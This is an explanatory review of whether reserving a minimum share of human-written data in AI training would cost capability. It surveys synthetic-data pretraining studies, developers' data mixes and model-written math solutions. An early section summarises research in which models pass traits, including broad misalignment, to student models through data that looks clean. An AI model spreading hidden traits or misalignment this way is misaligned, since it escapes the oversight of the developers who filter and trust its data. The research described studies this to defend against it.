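# The capability cost of reserving a share of AI training for human data

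## What does it mean to reserve a share of training for human data?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by processing enormous amounts of text. People wrote nearly all of the text that trained the first such models, but models now write a growing part of the training text, and each generation helps to train the next. The *human share* is the fraction of a model's training data that people produced, and a human-data *floor* is the lowest human share that a rule or pledge allows. A floor is meant to keep AI systems tied to human values, but it could make them less capable if developers have to use less model-written data than they would like.

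### How models train, and on what

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus of web pages, books, papers and code. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

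People can score a model's answers. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Burden, Chiodo and colleagues) describes how paid workers rate answers and millions of users click a thumb up or down. A verifier, an automatic check such as a unit test or comparison with a known answer, can also do the scoring. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with showing how well verifiers work, after which they became a standard tool of post-training.

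Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data, and it comes in several kinds. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 small models to compare some of these kinds in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. One of the human documents they print is a shop page for a Porsche 911 intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine. The page is a jumble of repeated headings and clipped phrases such as "Bolts in stock location with minor modifications." A model rewrote it in the style of Wikipedia to produce *rephrased data*. This version has the same figures in tidy paragraphs, but adds a closing remark that the part is "an ideal choice" for owners who want more performance. A second rewrite turned the page into questions and answers, but the model mistook the verb "bolts" for a noun and asked where the bolts go.

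A model-written textbook page is further removed from any human source. In the same study, the model read a web document, drafted an outline for a ten-chapter book, and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline covers spring training for the Baltimore Orioles baseball team.

The last kind is a model's own checked solution. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a school problem: a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The model writes out its step-by-step working, called a *reasoning trace* (16 / 2 = 8, then 8 / 2 = 4), and answers that there are 4 blue golf balls. If a verifier confirms that this matches the answer key, the trace can go into training. The model wrote all the text it learns to imitate, though a person may have written the problem.

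### The reason for a floor

The argument for reserving human data starts from the worry that models can pass traits to one another through data that looks clean. If they can, a line of models that train one another could drift towards values nobody chose, and a steady supply of text from people might limit that drift. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, discarded anything that was not a plain number sequence, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In another experiment, they used a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code to solve school mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with no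 visible sign of malice, yet models trained on those solutions gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for controls. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) presents a toy model of the drift in which the human share of the data falls at each step, and behaviour moves away from a human reference unless synthetic data mimics human data perfectly.

It is not yet clear how much of this applies to real training. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student were built from the same base model or closely matched ones. That is still a common case, since developers often train a model on its own successful attempts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) broadens the concern slightly, with evidence that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests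 the effect is much more limited. In the openly available models they tested, it appeared under LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. It also mostly vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. It is unclear whether these findings hold for OpenAI's models, which gave Cloud and colleagues their clearest results, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

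It is also not obvious that human text is the right anchor, since people write plenty of cruel and false things. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes having existing models rewrite the training corpus to carry the values the developer wants, which is nearly the opposite of a floor. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that human values also enter through written constitutions, objectives and evaluation criteria, which a developer can keep under human control whatever the training mix. The benefit of a floor is therefore a separate empirical question, and measuring the capability lost does not show whether a floor is worthwhile.

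### Has anyone proposed or adopted one?

No published law, developer's policy or research proposal found so far sets a minimum share of human data for training, though a company could have an internal rule that outsiders can't see. The closest proposal is *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that designers of generative models have to decide which original or authenticated data to retain, so that training stays tied to goals that people have set. It gives no minimum. It replots results from an older experiment in which a small model trained repeatedly on its own output did better when 10% of the original data was kept. But as the paper notes, the runs that kept this data also trained for twice as long in each generation, so 10% is not an estimate of how much is enough.

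Burden and colleagues want a legal right to human data. Holders of large collections from before 2022, when model-written text began to appear online in large amounts, would have to share them with competitors for a fee. This would make human data easier to get, but wouldn't require anyone to train on it. They add that even the European Union has no rule specifically for data contaminated by model-written text.

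Existing law concerns disclosure. Open Future's *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024) sets out the duty under the EU's AI Act to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. CSPLA (2024), an advisory council to the French culture ministry, lists a California act, AB 2013, as a law on training-data transparency. A developer could meet such a duty without using any human data, as long as it disclosed this.

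### Three choices that define a floor

A rule of "at least 50% human data" is ambiguous unless it specifies what counts as human data, what unit to count in, and which part of training the percentage covers. For example, a hypothetical model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, made up of 6 trillion tokens of text written by people, 3 trillion of rephrased web pages, and 1 trillion of model-written textbooks. Its post-training uses another 100 billion tokens, made up of 5 million answers written by people, at 200 tokens each, and 9.9 million model-written reasoning traces, at 10,000 tokens each.

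The human share of a training set depends mostly on whether rephrased data counts as human. In the invented run, the human share of pretraining is 60% if rephrased data counts as synthetic and 90% if it counts as human. One reason to count it as human is that a person supplied the subject and nearly all of the facts. But Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that wording alone can pass on a trait. They instructed a model to love dolphins, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unconnected with animals, and filtered out any paraphrase that strayed from the meaning. A student model trained on the rest chose the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction. The gain was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The experiment used one small model as both teacher and student, and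 only two of the five animal preferences passed on strongly, so it is suggestive at best. Still, if a floor is meant to keep out traits that come from models, counting rephrased text as human defeats much of its purpose. A stricter definition, that human data is text, code, solutions or judgments people produced without a model writing them, fits that purpose better.

Even then, some cases are hard to classify. When a user picks the better of two model answers, the judgment is human but both texts are synthetic. Web pages are a larger problem. Burden and colleagues say that current methods for detecting model-written text work poorly and that date stamps are easy to alter, so a developer may not know the human share of its own corpus. Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered web crawl as the "natural" text in their experiments, and nobody verified that people wrote it.

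The human share of training depends on what is counted. In the invented run, people wrote 34% of the post-training examples but only 1% of the tokens, because reasoning traces are much longer than the answers people write. If the developer trains on the human answers ten times and the traces once, human text is still 1% of the dataset but makes up 9% of the tokens the model trains on. Human data's share of compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, is even harder to determine. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which don't come from any existing dataset. People may supply the problems and the answer key, but these make up almost none of the tokens. A minimum human share of tokens would then require people to write solutions, even though the method's main attraction is that it can do without them.

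**Each stage or the total.** Over the whole run, 59% of the tokens are human. A 50% floor on the total is therefore satisfied, and the developer could drop every human answer from post-training without moving the figure by a tenth of a point. The same floor applied to each stage fails by a wide margin, since post-training stands at 1%. This matters for the rationale, because the experiments on inherited traits are fine-tuning experiments. A floor on the total would leave unprotected the very stage in which researchers have seen the transfer happen. (A developer that may pick its own definitions has room to keep a floor on paper only, which is a question about enforcement.)

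### How to state the cost

Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability, compute, money or time that a developer gives up for safety. This broad sense suits a rule about data. In the narrow sense, the term means a drop in general ability after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before that training, minus its score afterwards. The paper cites InstructGPT, among other work, for such losses. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Its developers mixed pretraining-style data back in during post-training to limit the loss, which took extra compute.

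A before-and-after score will not do for a floor, because a floor acts on the choice of data before training starts. The right comparison is between the best model a developer could train freely and the best it could train under the rule. Let *s* be the synthetic fraction of the data and *P(s)* the performance that the best recipe with that fraction reaches on a fixed compute budget. The budget should include the compute that wrote the synthetic text. A floor *h* means that *s* can be at most 1 − *h*, and its cost is

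T(h) = max { P(s) : 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 } − max { P(s) : 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 − h }

The first term is the best performance over all mixtures, and the second is the best over the mixtures that the floor permits. T(h) cannot be negative, because the permitted mixtures are a subset of all mixtures, and it never falls as the floor rises.

Let *s\** be the fraction of synthetic data at which P is highest. If *s\** is no larger than 1 − *h*, the developer's preferred mixture is allowed, so the two terms are equal and T(h) is zero. T(h) can be positive only when *h* is greater than 1 − *s\**, which means the floor requires more human data than the developer would otherwise use. Such a floor is *binding*. If P rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer under a binding floor will use as much synthetic data as the rule permits, and T(h) will be P(*s\**) − P(1 − *h*).

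Kang and colleagues found the best mixture in their pretraining runs at about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text. If the web text counts as human, a 50% floor on human data would not have reduced performance in those runs. An 80% floor would have bound, because it forces the synthetic share down from 30% to 20%. If better models write better training data, the best synthetic share, *s\**, may rise, and a floor that did not bind when a developer accepted it can start to bind later. Burden and colleagues observe that developers already have their own reasons to avoid *model collapse*, the decay that can set in when models train repeatedly on their own output. To that extent, a floor set only high enough to prevent collapse would seldom bind.

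T(h) is measured in the test's units, so two points on an easy test are hard to compare with two points on a hard one. A multiple of compute avoids this problem. Let *C* be the compute of the best free run and *C_h* the compute that the best permitted mixture needs to match it. The multiple is *C_h / C*, which equals 1 when the floor does not bind. A multiple of 2 means that the developer needs twice the compute to match the free run. At the larger data budgets in the study by Kang and colleagues, models trained with one third rephrased data reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. For that kind of run, a floor of 100% would therefore have a multiple of roughly 5 to 10. The multiple can also be infinite. The study's fitted curves suggest that web text alone levels off at a higher error than the mixture does, even with unlimited data and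 model size, and in that case no amount of compute would close the gap.

The three choices directly affect the formula. A run that meets a floor in every stage also meets it in total, provided the unit of counting is the same, but a run that meets it in total may miss it in some stages. A floor on each stage therefore allows fewer mixtures and reduces capability at least as much as the same floor on the total. P also differs from task to task. The same *h* could have no effect on the capability of a model that writes letters but greatly reduce that of a model that proves theorems, depending on how much synthetic data each would use without a floor.

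## Does synthetic text make pretraining better than human text alone?

Reserving a share of pretraining for human data reduces capability only if synthetic text makes pretraining better. In most published experiments it does, as long as ordinary web text stays in the mix. Training on synthetic text alone has had weaker results. The best synthetic share varies by study, from about an eighth to about three quarters. The controlled comparisons described here used models with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far smaller than the leading models.

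### What developers disclose about their mixes

The largest documented case is Trinity Large, an openly available model from Arcee AI with 400 billion parameters. Its pretraining mix held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project. About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages, and 0.8 trillion from rewriting and improving code files. If every generated token went into the mix once, the synthetic share was a little over 40%.

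DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, a guide for non-researchers, gives a higher figure of more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens, about half the mix, alongside 10 trillion curated web tokens. Both figures could be right if some synthetic documents were repeated in the mix or came from an older collection, but neither source explains the difference. The human share of Trinity Large's pretraining was therefore probably between 50% and 60%, assuming people wrote the rest. Nearly all of the synthetic part consists of rewrites, so a rule that counted rephrased data as human would put the share close to 100%.

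Microsoft's phi-4 is older, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how its developers chose the mix. In a series of trial runs of 1 trillion tokens each, they kept code and specially acquired material, such as books and academic papers, at a quarter of the tokens and varied how the rest was divided among filtered web pages, rewrites of web pages, and other synthetic text. In the final mix, filtered web pages and rewritten web pages each supply 15% of the training tokens. The rewrites contain about 290 billion distinct tokens, which the model went through about five times. According to Kang and colleagues, phi-4's developers argued that synthetic text particularly improves reasoning when the training budget is large, but acknowledged that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

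Less is public about other models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Calculating the synthetic share would also require the size of each model's whole mix. The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the mixes behind their best models. DatologyAI claims that frontier laboratories use rephrasing too, but it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells rephrasing as a service.

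These disclosures show that developers think synthetic text is worth paying for, but not how much it helped, because Arcee did not train a second Trinity Large on human text alone. Measuring the benefit requires experiments in which researchers change only the mix of human and synthetic text.

### One third rephrased text

Kang and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments. Their models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a small model, Mistral 7B, to produce encyclopaedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbook chapters from their unfiltered web crawl. They tried each kind of synthetic text alone, as two thirds of the mix, and as one third.

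The test measured each model's *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts the next token in text it did not train on. Lower loss is better. The test text came from 15 collections, including Wikipedia, patents, court opinions, novels and film subtitles.

The five- to tenfold speed-up from using one third rephrased data depended on mixing it with the raw web crawl. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on the crawl alone. Textbook chapters alone were clearly worse than the crawl, especially in short training runs. A mix with one third textbooks overtook the crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds never caught up. With rephrased text, the models did about equally well whether it made up one third or two thirds of the mix.

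Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to narrow down the best share of synthetic text. For encyclopaedia-style rewrites, it stayed at about 30% across all the sizes they tried. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% estimate is imprecise because the shares they list for this search jump from 20% to 50%. It must therefore rely on interpolation or on the main runs at one third. Since one third and two thirds gave similar results, the curve is probably quite flat around its peak, so a developer who missed the best share by some margin would probably lose little performance.

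A real developer would also probably see a smaller speed-up over well-chosen human text, because the human text in these experiments was an unfiltered crawl. Such a crawl is full of menus, adverts and broken sentences, which developers normally filter out before training. Some of the five- to tenfold gain therefore comes from cleaning up text that a filter would have removed.

### More than half synthetic

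Niklaus and colleagues started from better text and found a much higher best share. In their standard experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens. The human text was FineWeb-HQ, web pages that a classifier rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. Small language models rewrote such pages in one of four formats: a math problem with a worked solution, a table followed by a question, a list of frequently asked questions, or a tutorial.

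The rewrites are often crude. One source page is about Paul Revere Williams, an architect who designed houses for film stars in Los Angeles. The "mathematics problem" made from it contains no mathematics, just the question of who Williams was and a short biography as the answer. The table version lists seven famous clients, but the answer to its question about which celebrities used his designs has eight names.

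Even so, the rewrites raised scores considerably. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share in steps of ten percentage points. They averaged the scores over the four formats and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense, mathematics and table understanding. The score at 0% comes from a separate run on FineWeb-HQ alone.

| Synthetic share of tokens | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
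|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 11.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

The paper's main baseline is DCLM, another filtered web collection and the best of the four that the team tested. It scored 13.8, which is higher than the 0% figure. The best mixes gain 3 points over DCLM and 5 points over the web text used in the mix.

Two thirds of that 5-point gain comes from the first 10% of synthetic text, and scores are flat from 60% onwards. Repeating some of the runs with different random seeds typically moved scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the small differences between 60% and 90% are within the noise. A 50% floor for human text would have lowered these models' scores by about 0.4 points.

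Such a small amount of synthetic text may have helped so much because it taught the models how to take the tests. All four formats pose questions or lay out information for easy retrieval, which web pages rarely do. The benchmark that improved most was SQuAD v2, in which a model answers questions about a short passage. Its score rose from 42.6 with DCLM to 59.7 when half the mix was synthetic. SQuAD v2 makes up about a twelfth of the average, so this increase accounts for roughly half of the overall gain over DCLM at that share. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmarks. A developer could probably teach a model to answer questions in post-training instead, and some of the pretraining advantage might then disappear.

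The team also trained with no web text, only rewrites generated by a different model, Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Format | Synthetic only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

All four synthetic formats scored higher when mixed with human text than when used alone, though the difference for mathematics problems is too small to matter. Even alone, all four beat the 11.8 that FineWeb-HQ scored, whereas Kang and colleagues had found no such advantage for purely rephrased text. Only the mathematics format beat DCLM when used alone.

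Mixes with synthetic text scored lower than DCLM, a dataset of web text, on two tests of common sense. In HellaSwag, the model picks the likeliest continuation of an ordinary scene, and in PIQA it picks the sensible way to do a physical task. On HellaSwag, the table format scored 7.7 and DCLM scored 9.3.

The rewrites only partly explain the low HellaSwag scores. Training on FineWeb-HQ alone gave a score of just 7.5, while training on FineWeb pages that the classifier had marked as low quality gave 9.0. A filter that selects educational pages evidently discards the chatty, practical text that teaches a model how ordinary scenes unfold. Mixing tutorials with DCLM instead raised the score to 8.9. Removing the web text lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.3 points, depending on the format. To preserve a model's grasp of ordinary scenes, a floor on human data would have to protect ordinary human writing,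 including some that developers now filter out.

**Rewriting helped less when the human text was better.** The study's most important result for a floor on human data is that this kind of rewriting gained nothing on DCLM, the best human collection it tested. A half-and-half mix of DCLM and tutorials rewritten from its pages scored 13.7, against 13.8 for DCLM alone. The same procedure raised FineWeb-HQ from 11.8 to 14.3. The DCLM finding is a single result with one of the weaker formats and a small generator, and a better format might have helped DCLM too.

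A mix of the rewritten DCLM pages and FineWeb-HQ scored 14.8, one point above DCLM alone. The synthetic text may not account for the whole gain, because the mix also combined two collections with different strengths. The paper has no run that combines DCLM and FineWeb-HQ without rewriting, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from combining them.

An experiment on a larger model also found little difference between human and synthetic text when the human text was good. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three options for Steerling-8B's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully selected data. The options were high-quality web pages, synthetic questions and answers made from the same pages, and a mixture of the two. Each run used 10 billion tokens and the same mathematics data. Average scores rose from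 37.3% before mid-training to 44.0% with web text, 44.1% with synthetic text and 43.9% with the mixture. The developers chose the human text because it scored slightly higher on general knowledge and school mathematics.

The gains from synthetic text are nonetheless real. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the table experiment with models from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters, and in each case a half-synthetic mix beat FineWeb-HQ alone by about 5 points. They then used about 14,700 hours of high-end graphics processor time to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens. All four of its formats beat every existing collection they had tested, and tables scored highest, at 17.2. Synthetic text of this quality is cheap enough that price alone would not keep developers from using it.

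### DatologyAI's larger claims

DatologyAI makes stronger claims for BeyondWeb, its method of rephrasing web text. It says that BeyondWeb data beat the best public synthetic datasets by up to 5.1 points across 14 benchmarks, trained models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data, and let a model with 3 billion parameters outperform one with 8 billion on the same number of tokens. These are the vendor's own figures, and Niklaus and colleagues note that the company did not release the data.

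They did test two of BeyondWeb's prompts, one for continuing a web page in the same style and one for summarizing it. Mixed half and half with FineWeb-HQ, the continuations scored 13.7 and the summaries 13.0, so neither beat DCLM. These results are far from refuting BeyondWeb, because DatologyAI attributes its results to careful selection of source pages and a wide variety of rewrites, and running two prompts through a small generator reproduces neither. BeyondWeb's claimed speed-up of 7.7 times is within the range that Kang and colleagues found against raw web text, but both results depend heavily on which web text is the baseline.

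### Gains without a stronger teacher

In all the experiments so far, the synthetic text was generated by an already trained language model, which had usually been trained on far more data than the small model trained on its output. Some of the gain may therefore be a form of distillation, in which one model acquires abilities from another model's output. This is a serious problem for estimating how much a human-data floor would reduce capability at the frontier, because a developer building the world's best model has no better model to distill from.

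Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, designed a method for generating synthetic text without a stronger model. They start with a fixed collection of web documents and a model trained only on that collection. They then search the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and code that implements its idea, and train the model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they give the model documents from the collection one at a time, have it write new related ones, and train a fresh model on the old and new documents together. The search uses an outside model to represent documents as lists of numbers so that a program can find similar ones, but that model writes no text.

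In the larger version of the experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens but had only 50 billion distinct tokens of web text. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of filling the gap: repeating the web text 20 times, adding synthetic documents, or giving the model up to 20 times as much distinct web text. Adding synthetic documents consistently beat plain repetition and achieved what they call "a significant fraction" of the improvement from more real text. The comparison holds the number of training tokens equal but does not count the compute needed to write the synthetic documents.

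Fresh human text gave the best results, followed by synthetic text and then repeated human text. Synthetic text looks best when a developer has run out of new human text and would otherwise have to repeat the old. A required minimum share of human text would therefore reduce capability more for a developer who could meet it only by repetition than for one with plenty of unused human text.

Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, with returns diminishing quickly after about 40. The baseline's 20 passes are well beyond the harmless range, so the comparison overstates the benefit of synthetic text for a developer who needs to repeat its data only two or three times.

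A later document, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), reports the best synthetic shares for the same method. In runs of 1 trillion tokens, the best share found was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. The document presents this as a pattern in which larger models benefit from more synthetic text. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the 6-billion-parameter model was tested with only 0, 125 and 250 billion synthetic tokens. It did best at the highest setting, so its true best share could be well above 25%.

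### Why rewriting helps

A rewritten page usually contains no new facts, so it is not obvious why training on it would help. The most plausible explanation is that a model learns more from the same facts when the text states them compactly, in a useful form, and in several different ways.

Rewriting often makes text denser. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web pages as Wikipedia articles. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, while web documents in the source collection averaged 1,243. The researchers capped each rewrite at 1,024 tokens, which explains some of the difference. Still, if a rewrite keeps the main facts and drops the navigation links and sales talk, the same training budget covers more facts.

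The form of the text seems to matter more than its polish. Niklaus and colleagues applied different instructions to the same web pages and mixed each result half and half with FineWeb-HQ. The pages alone scored 11.8. Paraphrasing them in the style of Wikipedia raised the score to 13.1, turning them into varied questions and answers raised it to 14.6, and turning them into mathematics problems raised it to 15.3. Extracting the knowledge in a page and restating it as in a textbook did not improve the score. Questions and worked solutions probably help because they spell out connections that a web page leaves implicit. For example, if a page gives a building's height and its number of floors, a worked problem might divide one by the other.

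The third advantage is that synthetic text can present the same facts in varied forms instead of repeating the same text. A model that sees the same page 20 times can memorise its wording. If it sees the same facts as an article, a table and a set of questions, it has to predict different sequences of words that depend on the same information. The experiments of Yang and colleagues support this most directly, because their synthetic documents beat repetition even though no stronger model wrote them. According to the paper, the model went beyond paraphrase by picking out the central concept of a document and writing something new around it.

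Kang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that synthetic text helps because its vocabulary is closer to that of the test text. They compared how often individual words appeared in each collection and found that the raw web crawl was closest to the test text, even though mixes with synthetic text had lower loss.

If better models write better training text, a minimum share of human data that did not constrain training at first could later do so. For rephrasing, most of the evidence so far suggests that better models do not write better training text. Kang and colleagues had versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion version produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was no improvement and was worse for encyclopaedia-style rewrites. Niklaus and colleagues found that average scores stopped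 improving once the model doing the rephrasing had about 1 billion parameters.

Their detailed scores give less reason to expect that the capability lost to a floor on human data will stay small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose each time they used a larger generator to write mathematics problems: 10.6 with 270 million parameters, 12.4 with 1 billion, 13.5 with 4 billion, 14.0 with 12 billion and 14.3 with 27 billion. The average didn't show this gain because the reading score on SQuAD v2 fell from 53.8 with the 1-billion generator to 42.1 with the 27-billion one. A more capable generator may not clean up a web page any better, but it does seem to write better mathematics. So the best synthetic share could stay the same for general text while rising for technical subjects.

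### Why too much synthetic text hurts

Models tend to write in the same few ways, and they learn less from training text that varies too little. Niklaus and colleagues asked six small models for 10,000 mathematics problems each and compared how the outputs began. Qwen 3 started 7,619 of its problems with the same ten characters and used only 40 different openings in total, while SmolLM2, an open model from Hugging Face, used 1,897. Models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though only 57% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, against 79% for Qwen 3, and almost a quarter of its problems contained no numbers.

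The result suggests that sameness is a bigger problem than inaccuracy for small models learning general language. The experiment could have missed harm from errors, though, because the students were too small to do much mathematics and most of the benchmarks were barely sensitive to arithmetic mistakes. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, which may have helped in ways unrelated to variety.

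Synthetic text also leaves things out. Kang and colleagues found that models did badly on words that were common in the test text but rare in the training text. Their examples include Danish and Turkish words and the blank lines between paragraphs. The synthetic collections had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web crawl, as one would expect when a model converts everything to clean English prose. No single source covered everything, which helps explain why mixtures do well, since they combine the breadth of the crawl with the clarity of the rewrites.

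Text that a model writes from scratch has the worst record of any synthetic text. Textbook chapters were the weakest kind in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Niklaus and colleagues got a similar result with Cosmopedia, a public collection of model-written textbooks and stories. Used alone, it scored 10.3, below FineWeb-HQ and all of the rephrasing methods. A rewrite inherits the range of subjects and details in its source, while a chapter written from an outline contains only what the generator learned in training and happens to include. These experiments cover a single round of training on synthetic text and don't measure damage that builds up over repeated generations.

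### Why the studies disagree about the best share

| Source | Model and training tokens | Human text | Measure | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2–1 billion parameters, 1–50 billion tokens | Unfiltered web | Loss | About 30% for rephrased text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | Educational web pages | 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
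| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Filtered web, heavily repeated | Loss and question answering | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Filtered web, heavily repeated | Loss and question answering | About 25%, the highest share tested |
| *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* | 8 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens of mid-training | High-quality web | 6 benchmarks | No clear difference |

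The best share of synthetic text can depend on whether a developer wants the model to predict text or answer questions. In smaller experiments with the method of Yang and colleagues, using 200 billion training tokens, loss on two collections of ordinary text kept improving as the researchers added synthetic documents, but most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion synthetic tokens, just under 40% of the total.

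The two largest comparisons of rephrased text disagree about how much to use. Kang and colleagues measured loss and favored less synthetic text, while Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores and favored more. The type of test text probably explains part of the disagreement. Models predict subtitles, novels and court opinions better when they have seen many kinds of writing, so replacing web text with uniform prose makes those predictions worse. Question-like training text helps on benchmarks made up largely of questions, and the four formats supply plenty of it.

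The instructions given to the generator are probably just as important. Kang and colleagues used an encyclopaedia style and a plain question-and-answer style. Niklaus and colleagues found that encyclopaedia-style paraphrases were among the weaker options, and the high share of synthetic text that worked best in their study came from four formats they had designed to do better. Among those four, mathematics problems and tables did best at 70% to 80% synthetic text, while tutorials and frequently asked questions levelled off at 60%. Better instructions may raise the best share even if the generator models stay the same.

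The quality and supply of human text should also affect the best synthetic share, but their effect is hard to separate from other differences between the studies. The study with the rawest web text found one of the lower best shares, although poor human text should favour a higher one. Its rewrites came from the same raw pages, which may have limited their quality. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the scarcity of human text should have favoured synthetic documents, but the model that wrote them was trained only on that small collection. According to *Continually self-improving AI*, research that uses a stronger teacher model typically finds that training on synthetic text alone is more efficient. That claim is too sweeping, because purely synthetic text gave poor results in the studies by Kang and by Niklaus, but a better teacher could well raise the best share.

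The biggest gap in this evidence is the effect of model size. When Kang and colleagues trained larger models on the same 50 billion tokens, mixes with two thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind those with one third, and they concluded that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* draws the opposite conclusion from its two model sizes. Niklaus and colleagues found about the same gain at every size up to 6.2 billion parameters, but they tested only a 50% share and trained every model on 21 billion tokens, far too few for the largest. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, and by its developers' figures at least two fifths of its mix was synthetic, if they used everything they generated. Nobody has published a controlled test of whether that share was right for a model of its size.

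## Do model-written solutions teach mathematics and code better than human-written ones?

In pretraining, synthetic text mostly helped when developers mixed it with ordinary web text. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, several large open datasets for mathematics and programming now contain few human solutions. *Nemotron-Math* (2025) describes 7.5 million solutions to 347,000 problems. People posted the problems on two mathematics websites, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote every solution. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes fine-tuning a new model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 so that it learns R1's way of reasoning. The human share of tokens in such data is close to zero.

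Developers might prefer model-written solutions just because they are cheaper, so their choices don't show which kind teaches better. Testing that requires an experiment in which people and a model solve the same problems.

### The same 50 problems, solved by people and by a model

The closest match is an experiment by Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They picked 50 problems at random from a forum for competition mathematics. One asks for all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². Volunteers who had competed in such contests, now students, professors and engineers, wrote solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, generated 512 solutions to each problem. For each problem, the researchers kept one that had the right answer and was about as long as the human solution.

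They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from the same Qwen team, on each set. They tested each resulting model on 256 problems from two American contests, AIME and HMMT, with 64 attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, averaged here over the 64. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if the model's most common answer is correct.

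| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
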